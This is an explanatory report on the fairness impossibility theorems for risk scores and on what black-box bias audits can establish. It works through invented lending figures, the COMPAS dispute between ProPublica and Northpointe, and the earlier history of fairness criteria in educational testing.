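# Fairness impossibility theorems and the limits of black-box bias audits

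## What an outside auditor sees, and the fairness criteria in question

Banks, courts and employers use statistical models to predict how people will behave, for instance whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will be arrested again. A fairness criterion is a condition on how such a model's predictions compare between two groups, such as men and women. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved the fairness impossibility theorems, which state that several of the best-known criteria cannot all hold at once except in special cases. A bias audit checks a particular model against one or more fairness criteria. The auditor is often an outsider, such as a journalist or a nonprofit, who can send inputs to the model and read the outputs but cannot look inside.

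### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to help decide on personal loans. Each applicant supplies inputs, X, such as income, debts and employment. The protected attribute, A, is the group membership across which the auditor compares treatment, such as race or sex. Here it has two values, a and b, and may or may not be among the inputs. The model is meant to predict the true outcome, Y, also called the label, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The model uses X to compute a score, S, its estimate of the chance of repayment. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off of 0.5. The resulting decision, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

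Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. The figures are invented.

| Score S | Decision Ŷ | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | approve | 600 | 480 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.4 | refuse | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.2 | refuse | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

No real lender could fill in this whole table, because lenders see repayment or default only for the people they approved. Statisticians call this gap selective labels. Once we assume outcomes for the people who were rejected, we can calculate five rates from the counts.

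| Rate | What it measures | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of applicants who would repay | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Selection rate | share of applicants whom the lender approves | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves | 120/400 = 30% | 60/600 = 10% |
| False negative rate | share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses | 120/600 = 20% | 160/400 = 40% |
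| Share of correct flags | share of approved applicants who repay | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |

A "flag" is a positive decision, Ŷ = 1, and the share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value. A flag is good news for a loan applicant but usually bad news for a criminal defendant, because in criminal justice Y = 1 typically stands for a new arrest and the flag marks a person as high risk. So a false positive in lending is someone who got a loan and defaulted, while a false positive in criminal justice is someone rated high risk who was not arrested again. The arithmetic is the same in both settings, but the error harms different parties.

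### The criteria

In the formulas below, P(A | B) is the share of people in group B who have property A.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender misses it by 30 percentage points. The formula does not include the true outcome Y, which is important for an auditor who has no outcome data.

Error-rate balance requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave it the name equalized odds and wrote it as a single condition that must hold for y = 0 and for y = 1:

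P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)

With y = 0, this equates the groups' false positive rates. With y = 1, it equates their true positive rates (the share of people who would repay that the lender approves), and therefore their false negative rates. The lender meets neither condition. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only the y = 1 condition, so people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. In the example, that chance is 80% in group a and 60% in group b.

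Both conditions concern decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines two closely related conditions for scores. Balance for the positive class requires the average score among people with Y = 1 to be the same in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same among people with Y = 0. The lender's would-be repayers average about 0.71 in group a and 0.58 in group b. Its would-be defaulters average 0.44 and 0.28.

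Predictive parity turns the condition around. It starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Here the lender passes, since 80% of approved applicants repay in either group.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every value of the score. Among people with score s, a fraction s should have the positive outcome, in each group separately:

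P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s

The lender passes again, because 40% of the applicants who scored 0.4 would repay in each group (80 of 200 in group a and 40 of 100 in group b). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "calibration" for a weaker condition that drops the final "= s" and requires only that the two groups have equal outcome rates at each score. If people who scored 0.9 repaid 80% of the time in both groups, the model would satisfy Chouldechova's condition but fail the one from Kleinberg and colleagues. The weaker condition is the natural choice for scores that aren't probabilities, such as a scale from 1 to 10.

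Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still break predictive parity at a given cut-off, although the two criteria look similar. If the lender lowers its cut-off to 0.1, it approves everybody. The scores remain calibrated, but the share of approvals that are correct is now the base rate, which is 60% in one group and 40% in the other.

All of these criteria can be computed from the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't use the inputs X. Two other criteria use the inputs. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs, given a stated measure of similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's output would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different and everything it causes had changed accordingly.

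Real data almost never show exact equality between groups, so an auditor needs a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as compliant. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses δ for this tolerance and tests the hypothesis that the gap is at most δ against the hypothesis that it exceeds δ. An auditor refutes a criterion by showing that the gap exceeds δ and confirms it by showing that the gap is at most δ. An auditor may be able to do only one of these, and with too little evidence can do neither.

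### What the auditor holds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by the auditor's level of access. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs, submits them and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers set during training). Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as documentation, source code and training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, liken the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car but not inspect its components. They call any auditor not hired by the audited organisation "third-party", including regulators, journalists and nonprofits. Some third-party auditors never tell the company about the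 audit, so they get no cooperation.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues reserve "black-box" for systems that return only a yes or no, and note that access to scores is often called "gray-box". A lender's website, for example, might show only an approval, or it might show an interest rate that moves with the score. This report counts both as black-box access because the auditor sees only outputs, though the difference affects how much a single query reveals.

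Black-box access lets an auditor query a model, but most of the criteria also depend on facts about people. A query returns a decision or a score for a given X. It does not reveal how common that X is among real applicants, which group such an applicant belongs to, or whether the applicant would repay. The auditor has to supply that information. Demographic parity requires group labels and a reference population, the set of people about whom the conclusion is meant to hold. Error rates, predictive parity and calibration also require true outcomes.

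Papers on black-box auditing often assume that the auditor has the true outcomes, Y. In the credit example that Pitsiorlas and colleagues use, the auditor submits applicant profiles and observes the decisions, but the test of equal opportunity runs on a pool of cases already labelled with Y. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on auditing large language models, similarly assumes that the auditor has the true label and group of every text in the pool, and that only the model is closed. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how many queries a test needs, but much less so for a nonprofit auditing a lender, since the lender has the best repayment data.

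A nonprofit's test of the online lender Upstart illustrates what an outsider can learn from queries alone. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. According to the public radio station WSHU (2020), the group had applied for dozens of loans as the same fictional man, a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York earning $50,000, and changed only the college. The test is good evidence of how one input affects one profile, but it cannot give an approval rate for any group because it used only one invented applicant. The National Consumer Law Center's *Examples of Discrimination* (2025) later reported, under the heading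 of a monitor's report on Upstart, that the model neither looked at race nor used proxies for it, and still approved Black applicants at lower rates.

### Queries and records

In a records audit, the auditor obtains scores that the system has already given to real people, rather than querying the system, and links them to what happened to those people afterwards. The records therefore cover a real population and include outcomes for at least some of the people in it. However, the auditor does not control the inputs, and so cannot find out what score a person would have received with one answer changed.

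New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, makes a similar distinction. As Cen and Alur explain, its rules call for "historical data", collected while employers used the tool. They allow "test data", which can include synthetic inputs, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then include how the auditor obtained or generated the test data.

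The best-known bias audit is ProPublica's records audit of COMPAS, a risk tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. The 2016 article about it, *Machine Bias*, set off the argument that led to the impossibility theorems. The article describes scores derived from 137 questions by a calculation that Northpointe would not disclose. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, rather than by querying the tool. They kept the pretrial cases and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The outcome Y was a new arrest within two years, and the flag was any score above "low".

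Among Black defendants without a new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795, or 45%. Among white defendants without one it had flagged 349 of 1,488, or 23%. The opposite error ran the other way: 28% of the Black defendants who did have a new arrest had a low score, against 48% of the white defendants. In the terms above, ProPublica had refuted error-rate balance, and by a wide margin. (The data have a flaw of their own. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how the two-year files were put together, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

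Northpointe answered that these were the wrong statistics. Its successor, equivant, criticizes them on its page *Response to ProPublica* for ignoring the two groups' different base rates, which in these data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, by Chouldechova's count. The company pointed to predictive parity instead, and ProPublica's own counts roughly support this: 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest.

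In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested the same files and found that a given score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, the rearrest rate was 73% for white and 75% for Black defendants, and among medium-risk defendants it was 53% and 56%. The rates differed more in the low-risk category, at 29% and 35%. This is calibration in Chouldechova's weaker sense, since a COMPAS score of 7 was never an estimate of a 70% chance of rearrest. They also objected to reducing a three-level tool to a yes-or-no flag. But when they recomputed the error rates, the gap remained. The false positive rate was 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants, or 14% and 5% if only the "high" category counted as a flag. ProPublica stood by its findings.

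So the two camps barely disagreed about the numbers. They had measured different things in the same data, and each had found roughly what it said it had found. This leaves the mathematical question of whether any risk score could have satisfied both camps when base rates differ, as they did in Broward County. It also leaves a question about evidence. Without Florida's strong open-records laws, the reporters might have had, at best, a way to enter answers into COMPAS and see the score. Could they then have told whether any of these criteria held?

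## The proofs that calibration and equal error rates conflict

Only a risk score that predicted every new arrest correctly could have satisfied both camps in Broward County. Two proofs from 2016 establish this. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for the scores themselves, calibration within groups conflicts with equal mean scores across groups for each outcome class. Chouldechova shows that predictive parity conflicts with error-rate balance when the prediction is a yes-or-no flag. Each proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

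### From calibration to perfect prediction

If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's mean score equals its base rate. In the lending example, 200 applicants in group a scored 0.4. Their scores add up to 200 × 0.4 = 80, and calibration requires that 80 of them would repay. The sum of the scores equals the number of applicants who would repay at every score, so the two are also equal for the whole group. The scores add up to 480 + 80 + 40 = 600 in group a and 240 + 40 + 120 = 400 in group b, and these are the numbers who would repay. Each group has 1,000 applicants, so the mean scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the base rates.

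Now split a group by outcome. Let p be its base rate, x the mean score of its negatives (people with Y = 0) and y the mean score of its positives (people with Y = 1). Negatives make up a share 1 − p of the group and positives a share p, so the group's mean score is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration sets this equal to p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

The lender's figures fit. In group a, 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.707 = 0.6, and in group b, 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.4.

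For a given p, the equation describes a straight line of possible pairs (x, y), which is easier to see after rearranging:

y = 1 − [(1 − p)/p] x

Every such line passes through the point x = 0, y = 1, and its slope depends only on the base rate. The lender's two lines have slopes of −2/3 and −3/2.

Balance for the positive and negative classes requires both groups to have the same x and the same y, so that pair must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, so do the slopes, and the lines cross only at x = 0, y = 1. At that point the negatives average 0 and the positives average 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every negative must have scored exactly 0 and every positive exactly 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

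The theorem's two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. When the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and any point on them satisfies both calibration and equal error rates.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group would repay. The lender has good data on group a and gives its members scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in equal numbers, but it cannot distinguish between members of group b and gives them all 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet would-be repayers average 0.68 in group a and 0.5 in group b. The lender could restore balance by giving everyone 0.5. Giving everyone the shared base rate always meets the conditions, but it doesn't help the lender identify who will repay. Whether more informative scores can also meet them depends on the data. Kleinberg and colleagues show that deciding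 this is NP-complete if people with identical inputs must get identical scores, so no efficient general method is known.

The conflict remains even if calibration is loosened a little. In 2024 Stewart, Eva, Slank and Stern replaced it with the weaker condition that each group's mean score differ from its base rate by the same amount in the same direction. A score that is on average five points too high in both groups would meet this condition. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives the same result from its own proof. Let p be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the mean scores of negatives and positives, which are the same in both groups. If the common error is c, the equation for each group becomes (1 − p)x + py = p + c. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes c and, because the base rates differ, gives y − x = 1. For scores between 0 and 1, that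 again means x = 0 and y = 1.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact equality is a high bar, so Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose each condition holds up to a relative error ε. At each score, the number of positives may differ from the sum of the scores by a factor of 1 ± ε, and the two groups' mean scores in each outcome class may differ by the same factor. Define

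f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

If a risk score meets all the conditions to within a tolerance ε, then either the two groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε). So the conditions can all nearly hold only in cases close to one of the two exceptions, equal base rates or perfect prediction.

How close depends heavily on ε, because of the square root. With a relative error of 1%, f is about 0.105. Broward County's base rates were 12 points apart, so a tool that met the conditions to within 1% would have had to give defendants with a new arrest a mean score of almost 0.9. With a relative error of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out there.

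Matsui Smola and Smola give a sharper accounting. For a calibrated score it comes down to this equation:

(p_a − p_b) · [1 − (y_a − x_a)] = p_b · (y_a − y_b) + (1 − p_b) · (x_a − x_b)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the gaps in mean scores among positives and among negatives. The left-hand side is the base-rate gap multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the score better separates positives from negatives in group a. For the lender, the left side is 0.2 × (1 − 0.267) and the right side is 0.4 × 0.127 + 0.6 × 0.16, both about 0.147.

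This shows how large the unavoidable imbalance is. A calibrated score never gives positives a lower average than negatives, so the weighted gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap, which is 12 points in Broward County. On a 100-point scale, a calibrated tool there would have to score positives at least 58 points above negatives on average to bring both mean-score gaps within 5 points. The lender's model separates them by 27 points in group a. But if the base rates differed by less than 5 points, even a tool that gave everyone their group's base rate would meet that limit. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study relaxed versions of the same two criteria using other measures of the distance between distributions.

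### The same conflict for flags

Chouldechova's proof starts from the four counts that describe any yes-or-no prediction. For a group of N people with base rate p, they are:

| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome (Y = 1) | true positives: (1 − FNR) · pN | false negatives: FNR · pN | pN |
| Negative outcome (Y = 0) | false positives: FPR · (1 − p)N | true negatives: (1 − FPR) · (1 − p)N | (1 − p)N |

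FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. If PPV is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so

FPR · (1 − p)N = (1 − FNR) · pN · (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

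The lender's rates satisfy it: 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% in group a, and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 10% in group b.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, each of the last two factors is the same for both groups. The first factor, p/(1 − p), rises with the base rate. So the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) trace the conflict to terms that the measures share. PPV is the true positives divided by all flagged people, and the true positive rate is the true positives divided by all actual positives. As shares of the group, the four counts (true and false positives and negatives) add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. Fixing the base rate leaves two free, and fixing the two error rates then determines the PPV. Outside the exceptions, no model can equalize both PPV and the error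 rates across groups, though Patty and Penn add that people often misread impossibility theorems as claims that something is difficult or rare.

The identity can now be applied to Broward County. Chouldechova's version of the data has 6,150 people, of whom 3,696 are Black and 2,454 white, with base rates of 51% and 39%. Imagine a tool that gives both groups a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4, which is roughly the range COMPAS was in. The false positive rates are then

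Black defendants: (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.42

white defendants: (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 ≈ 0.26

That is about 750 of the 1,810 Black defendants with no new arrest, and about 380 of the 1,500 white ones. The calculation used no information about the tool's inputs or design.

COMPAS's actual gap in false positive rates was wider, at more than 20 points, because its false negative rates also differed. The identity proves that some imbalance had to appear at any cut-off where the tool met predictive parity, but not that it had to be this large. The gap did not come only from defendants with long records. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

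A designer can choose where the imbalance falls. One option is to equalize PPV and false positive rates, but this can greatly increase one group's false negative rate. Chouldechova calculates that with PPV at 0.591, the value observed for white defendants, matching the white false positive rate would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 0.7. The tool would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Another option is to equalize both error rates and let PPV differ. With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups, PPV would be 68% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in at least some cases, and notes that a different cut-off for each group can achieve it.

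The exceptions to this theorem are slightly broader than those of Kleinberg and colleagues. If PPV is 1, there are no false positives, so both groups have a false positive rate of zero whatever their base rates. A lender that approved only people certain to repay, and approved half of the would-be repayers in each group, would meet predictive parity and error-rate balance despite refusing the other half. Matsui Smola and Smola add the opposite case, a flag that is never right. The lender would no longer qualify if the share of would-be repayers among refused applicants also had to be equal across groups, because that share is larger in the group with the higher base rate.

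### Mean scores, cut-offs and a gap between the theorems

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns mean scores, and Chouldechova's assumes predictive parity at a cut-off, which calibration does not guarantee. The two theorems are often summarized as showing that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates when base rates differ, which is too strong if taken literally.

A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, because the PPV at a cut-off is the mean score of the people above it, and that mean can differ between groups. Suppose 400 people in each group are flagged for scoring above 0.5. In the first group, 300 of them score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6. In the second, 100 score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6. The score can be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but 82.5% of the flags are correct in the first and 67.5% in the second. In Chouldechova's analysis, COMPAS met predictive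 parity only at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale.

This leaves room for a calibrated, imperfect score with equal error rates at one particular cut-off. Here is an invented lender that has one, again with 1,000 applicants per group and base rates of 60% and 40%:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 600 | 480 |
| a | 0.30 | 400 | 120 |
| b | 0.64 | 500 | 320 |
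| b | 0.16 | 500 | 80 |

In both groups, each score matches the repayment rate of the applicants who receive it, so the model is calibrated within groups. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of would-be repayers and 30% of would-be defaulters in each group, so the error rates are exactly equal. Predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's theorem requires, because 80% of approvals are correct in group a and 64% in group b. Mean scores also differ between groups a and b, at 0.70 and 0.54 for would-be repayers and 0.45 and 0.30 for would-be defaulters. The equal error rates depend on the cut-off. At 0.7, the lender approves the same applicants in group a but nobody in group b.

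Mean scores and error rates are closely related. A person with a score of 0.3 clears 30% of the cut-offs between 0 and 1. So the mean score of the negatives is the false positive rate averaged over every cut-off, and the mean score of the positives is the average true positive rate. If two groups had equal error rates at every cut-off, their mean scores in each outcome class would also be equal, and the first theorem would apply. Therefore, when base rates differ, a calibrated but imperfect score must have unequal error rates at some cut-offs.

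In practice, error rates may well differ between groups at most thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots error rates for a simulated calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap does not close at any threshold. The groups' PPV curves nearly coincide in that simulation, so Chouldechova's identity applies, at least approximately, across the whole range. COMPAS also had unequal error rates across the range of thresholds that Chouldechova examined.

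### Demographic parity conflicts with both

When base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, error-rate balance and calibration conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola prove all three conflicts together, applying each criterion to the whole range of scores. Demographic parity then means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Error-rate balance means that positives have the same score distribution in both groups, and that negatives do too.

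The conflict between demographic parity and calibration has the shortest proof. Calibration makes each group's mean score equal its base rate, p_a or p_b, while demographic parity makes the two mean scores equal, so the base rates must be equal too. If they differ, no score can satisfy both conditions. Even a perfect score violates demographic parity, because it selects each group at its base rate.

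For demographic parity and error-rate balance, write a group's selection rate as a mixture of its positives and negatives, with TPR for the true positive rate:

selection rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their selection rates is

(p_a − p_b) · (TPR − FPR)

In the invented example above, the difference is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, which matches the lender's approval rates of 60% for group a and 50% for group b. With unequal base rates, the gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the lender approves future defaulters as often as future repayers. If this is true at every cut-off, the score carries no information about the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues also note this conflict but don't mention the exception for uninformative scores. For example, a lender that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy demographic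 parity and both balance conditions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines how the conflict between these two criteria depends on the imbalance in base rates.

The original theorem applies again when a model must satisfy both error-rate balance and calibration, and perfect prediction is the only exception. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this for Chouldechova's weaker form of calibration, which slightly widens the exception. A model that gave 0.3 to every defaulter and 0.7 to every repayer would qualify, because each person's outcome could be read from their score even though the scores are wrong as probabilities.

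These results also allow decisions at a single cut-off to satisfy demographic parity when the scores themselves do not. Suppose half of group a scores 0.8 and half 0.4, while half of group b scores 0.6 and half 0.2. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the scores can be calibrated for both groups, and a cut-off of 0.5 selects exactly half of each.

### Forerunners in educational testing

Much of this was known in the 1970s. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American psychologists began to ask whether admission and employment tests discriminated by race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single regression line, fitted to everyone to predict later performance from test scores, gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for one group. Her definition is closely related to calibration.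 Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of such bias.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that the groups could still have very different outcomes. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be equal across groups. The lender in the original example fails this test because it selects 600 people from group a, where 600 would repay, and 300 from group b, where 400 would, giving ratios of 1 and 0.75.

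Richard Darlington put these proposals into a common form the same year, using correlations. Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2, and the correlation between score and outcome is 0.5. How strongly may the score correlate with group membership? Cleary's criterion requires 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A criterion under which group has no direct effect on the score once the outcome is known, which resembles error-rate balance, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Demographic parity requires 0. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group. These are the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later, although Darlington's formulas describe correlations and not rates. (Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the formula for Cleary's criterion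 also needs normally distributed data.)

The modern criteria soon followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates together, a criterion known as error-rate balance. Work on quantitative definitions of test fairness then largely stopped. In 2001 Cole wrote that it had produced no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair.

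### What the theorems assume

The proofs make few assumptions. There are two groups, a yes-or-no outcome occurs for some but not all members of each, and scores lie between 0 and 1. Like the criteria, the theorems concern only the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction, meaning how often each combination occurs.

For that reason, the method used to produce the scores does not matter. Kleinberg and colleagues allow any rule that turns information about people into scores, including one that randomizes, and they stress that their result also applies to human decision-makers. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others generates the same four counts as COMPAS, and Chouldechova's identity holds for those counts. More data or a better algorithm would help only by moving the predictions closer to perfect. The conflict remains whether or not the model has access to the protected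 attribute.

The theorems also hold regardless of why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex a higher average score than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average score than carriers of the other. This is true whether the difference in carrier rates is genetic or environmental.

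The proofs do not need a causal graph either. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) reproduces a proof that uses a graph, but the graph's links represent statistical dependence and have no direction. Error-rate balance at every cut-off removes the link between group and score, and calibration removes the link between group and outcome. Group and outcome must then be independent, so the base rates are equal. This proof assumes that every combination of group, score and outcome can occur, which excludes perfect prediction.

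Y is the recorded outcome. In Broward County that was a new arrest, but Chouldechova points out that the outcome of interest was a new offence. If the police caught offenders in one group more often than in the other, the groups could offend at the same rate and still have different base rates of arrest. The same conflict would then apply to any imperfect tool judged against arrests.

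## What the conflict means for a verdict of biased or unbiased

If an audit requires both exact predictive parity and exact error-rate balance, almost every tool will fail it wherever base rates differ. Even the best tool that anyone could build from the available data fails, so the auditor can't judge from a failure how well the tool was built. The same is true of a checklist that requires both exact calibration and equal error rates at every cut-off.

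An audit that checks only some fairness criteria can produce either verdict. COMPAS was biased by ProPublica's criterion and unbiased by Northpointe's, on nearly the same data. Companies and their critics can often get the verdict they want by picking the criterion after seeing the results. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) warns that a developer could claim fairness on one "cherry-picked" criterion while doing badly on several others. The auditor should therefore name the criterion and the tolerance before the test and explain why they suit the decision at stake. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) recommends setting the tolerance in advance with stakeholders and subject experts.

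### How much a tolerance changes

The earlier calculation for Broward County, with base rates of 51% and 39%, gave an imagined tool a PPV and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. Its false positive rates were then 16 points apart. Now let the PPV and the true positive rate differ a little, in whichever direction narrows that gap, and apply Chouldechova's identity again:

| PPV (Black / white) | True positive rate (Black / white) | Gap in false positive rates |
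|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 16.1 points |
| 62.5% / 57.5% | 57.5% / 62.5% | 6.4 points |
| 63% / 57% | 57% / 63% | 4.5 points |
| 72.5% / 67.5% | 67.5% / 72.5% | 4.3 points |

Allowing five points of slack on two measures removes about 10 of the 16 points on the third. The remaining 6.4 points in the second row still fail a five-point tolerance, but the third row passes a six-point tolerance. An auditor who had not fixed the tolerance beforehand could reverse the verdict by changing it by one point. The more accurate tool in the last row passes at five points.

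A loose tolerance has the opposite problem. A tool could give every Black defendant a score of 0.475 and every white defendant 0.425. Each score would be within 3.5 points of the group's base rate, and the two groups' mean scores would differ by 5 points, both among people with a new arrest and among people without one. The tool would meet calibration and both balance conditions to within 5 points, yet it would use no information about anyone except their race. A checklist with tolerances therefore also needs a minimum standard of accuracy.

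The auditor must also decide whether to measure gaps as differences or as ratios. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research. A lender that approved 4% of one group and 2% of another would meet a five-point limit on the difference but fail the four-fifths rule, because the ratio would be only 50%.

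### How close real models come

Bell and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than people think because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted combinations of error rates and PPVs on a grid. Across all pairs of base rates, the number that met all three criteria rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

They then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census data. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, an optimisation program searched for a list of people to flag that gave the groups nearly the same false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. Up to 70% of the flags could be correct. The program found such a list, for at least one list size, in 29 of the 32 cases.

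This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program had access to everyone's true outcome when it chose the list. Bell and colleagues reason that if such a list exists, so does a model that would select it, but that model could be a lookup table of names. They leave open how to find a usable model.

Short lists also make the task easier. If half of a population is positive and the program flags 5% of people, with 70% of flags correct, the true positive rate is 7% and the false positive rate is 3%. When both rates are this low, they can't differ much between groups. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men were positive, and the program succeeded only with lists of 5% to 10% of patients. When the outcome is rare, even a short list catches a large share of the positives, so the groups' rates can differ more. On the Ukrainian German-language examination, where base rates were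 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no list size worked.

Gultchin and colleagues trained models with a penalty for whichever gap between groups was largest. On the COMPAS data, averaged over 40 runs, the gap in true positive rates fell from about 20 points to 9, while the gap in false positive rates was 4 points and the gap in PPV was 12. On an American education survey, the PPV gap was 21 points. All the gaps fell to 4 points or less only on a set of coloured images of handwritten digits, which the researchers made to study a highly accurate model. The results suggest that training can spread the imbalance more evenly, but on records about people it left some gaps larger than a five-point tolerance would allow.

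The two criteria can also be applied to different outputs. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions made from them at one shared cut-off to have equal error rates. This is possible if some decision rule has equal error rates and, in each group, a PPV at or above the cut-off and a share of positives below the cut-off among the people it does not flag. They adjusted the real COMPAS scores using a cut-off of 0.54, which removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The adjustment uses group membership and partly randomises the scores, and the PPVs remain unequal.

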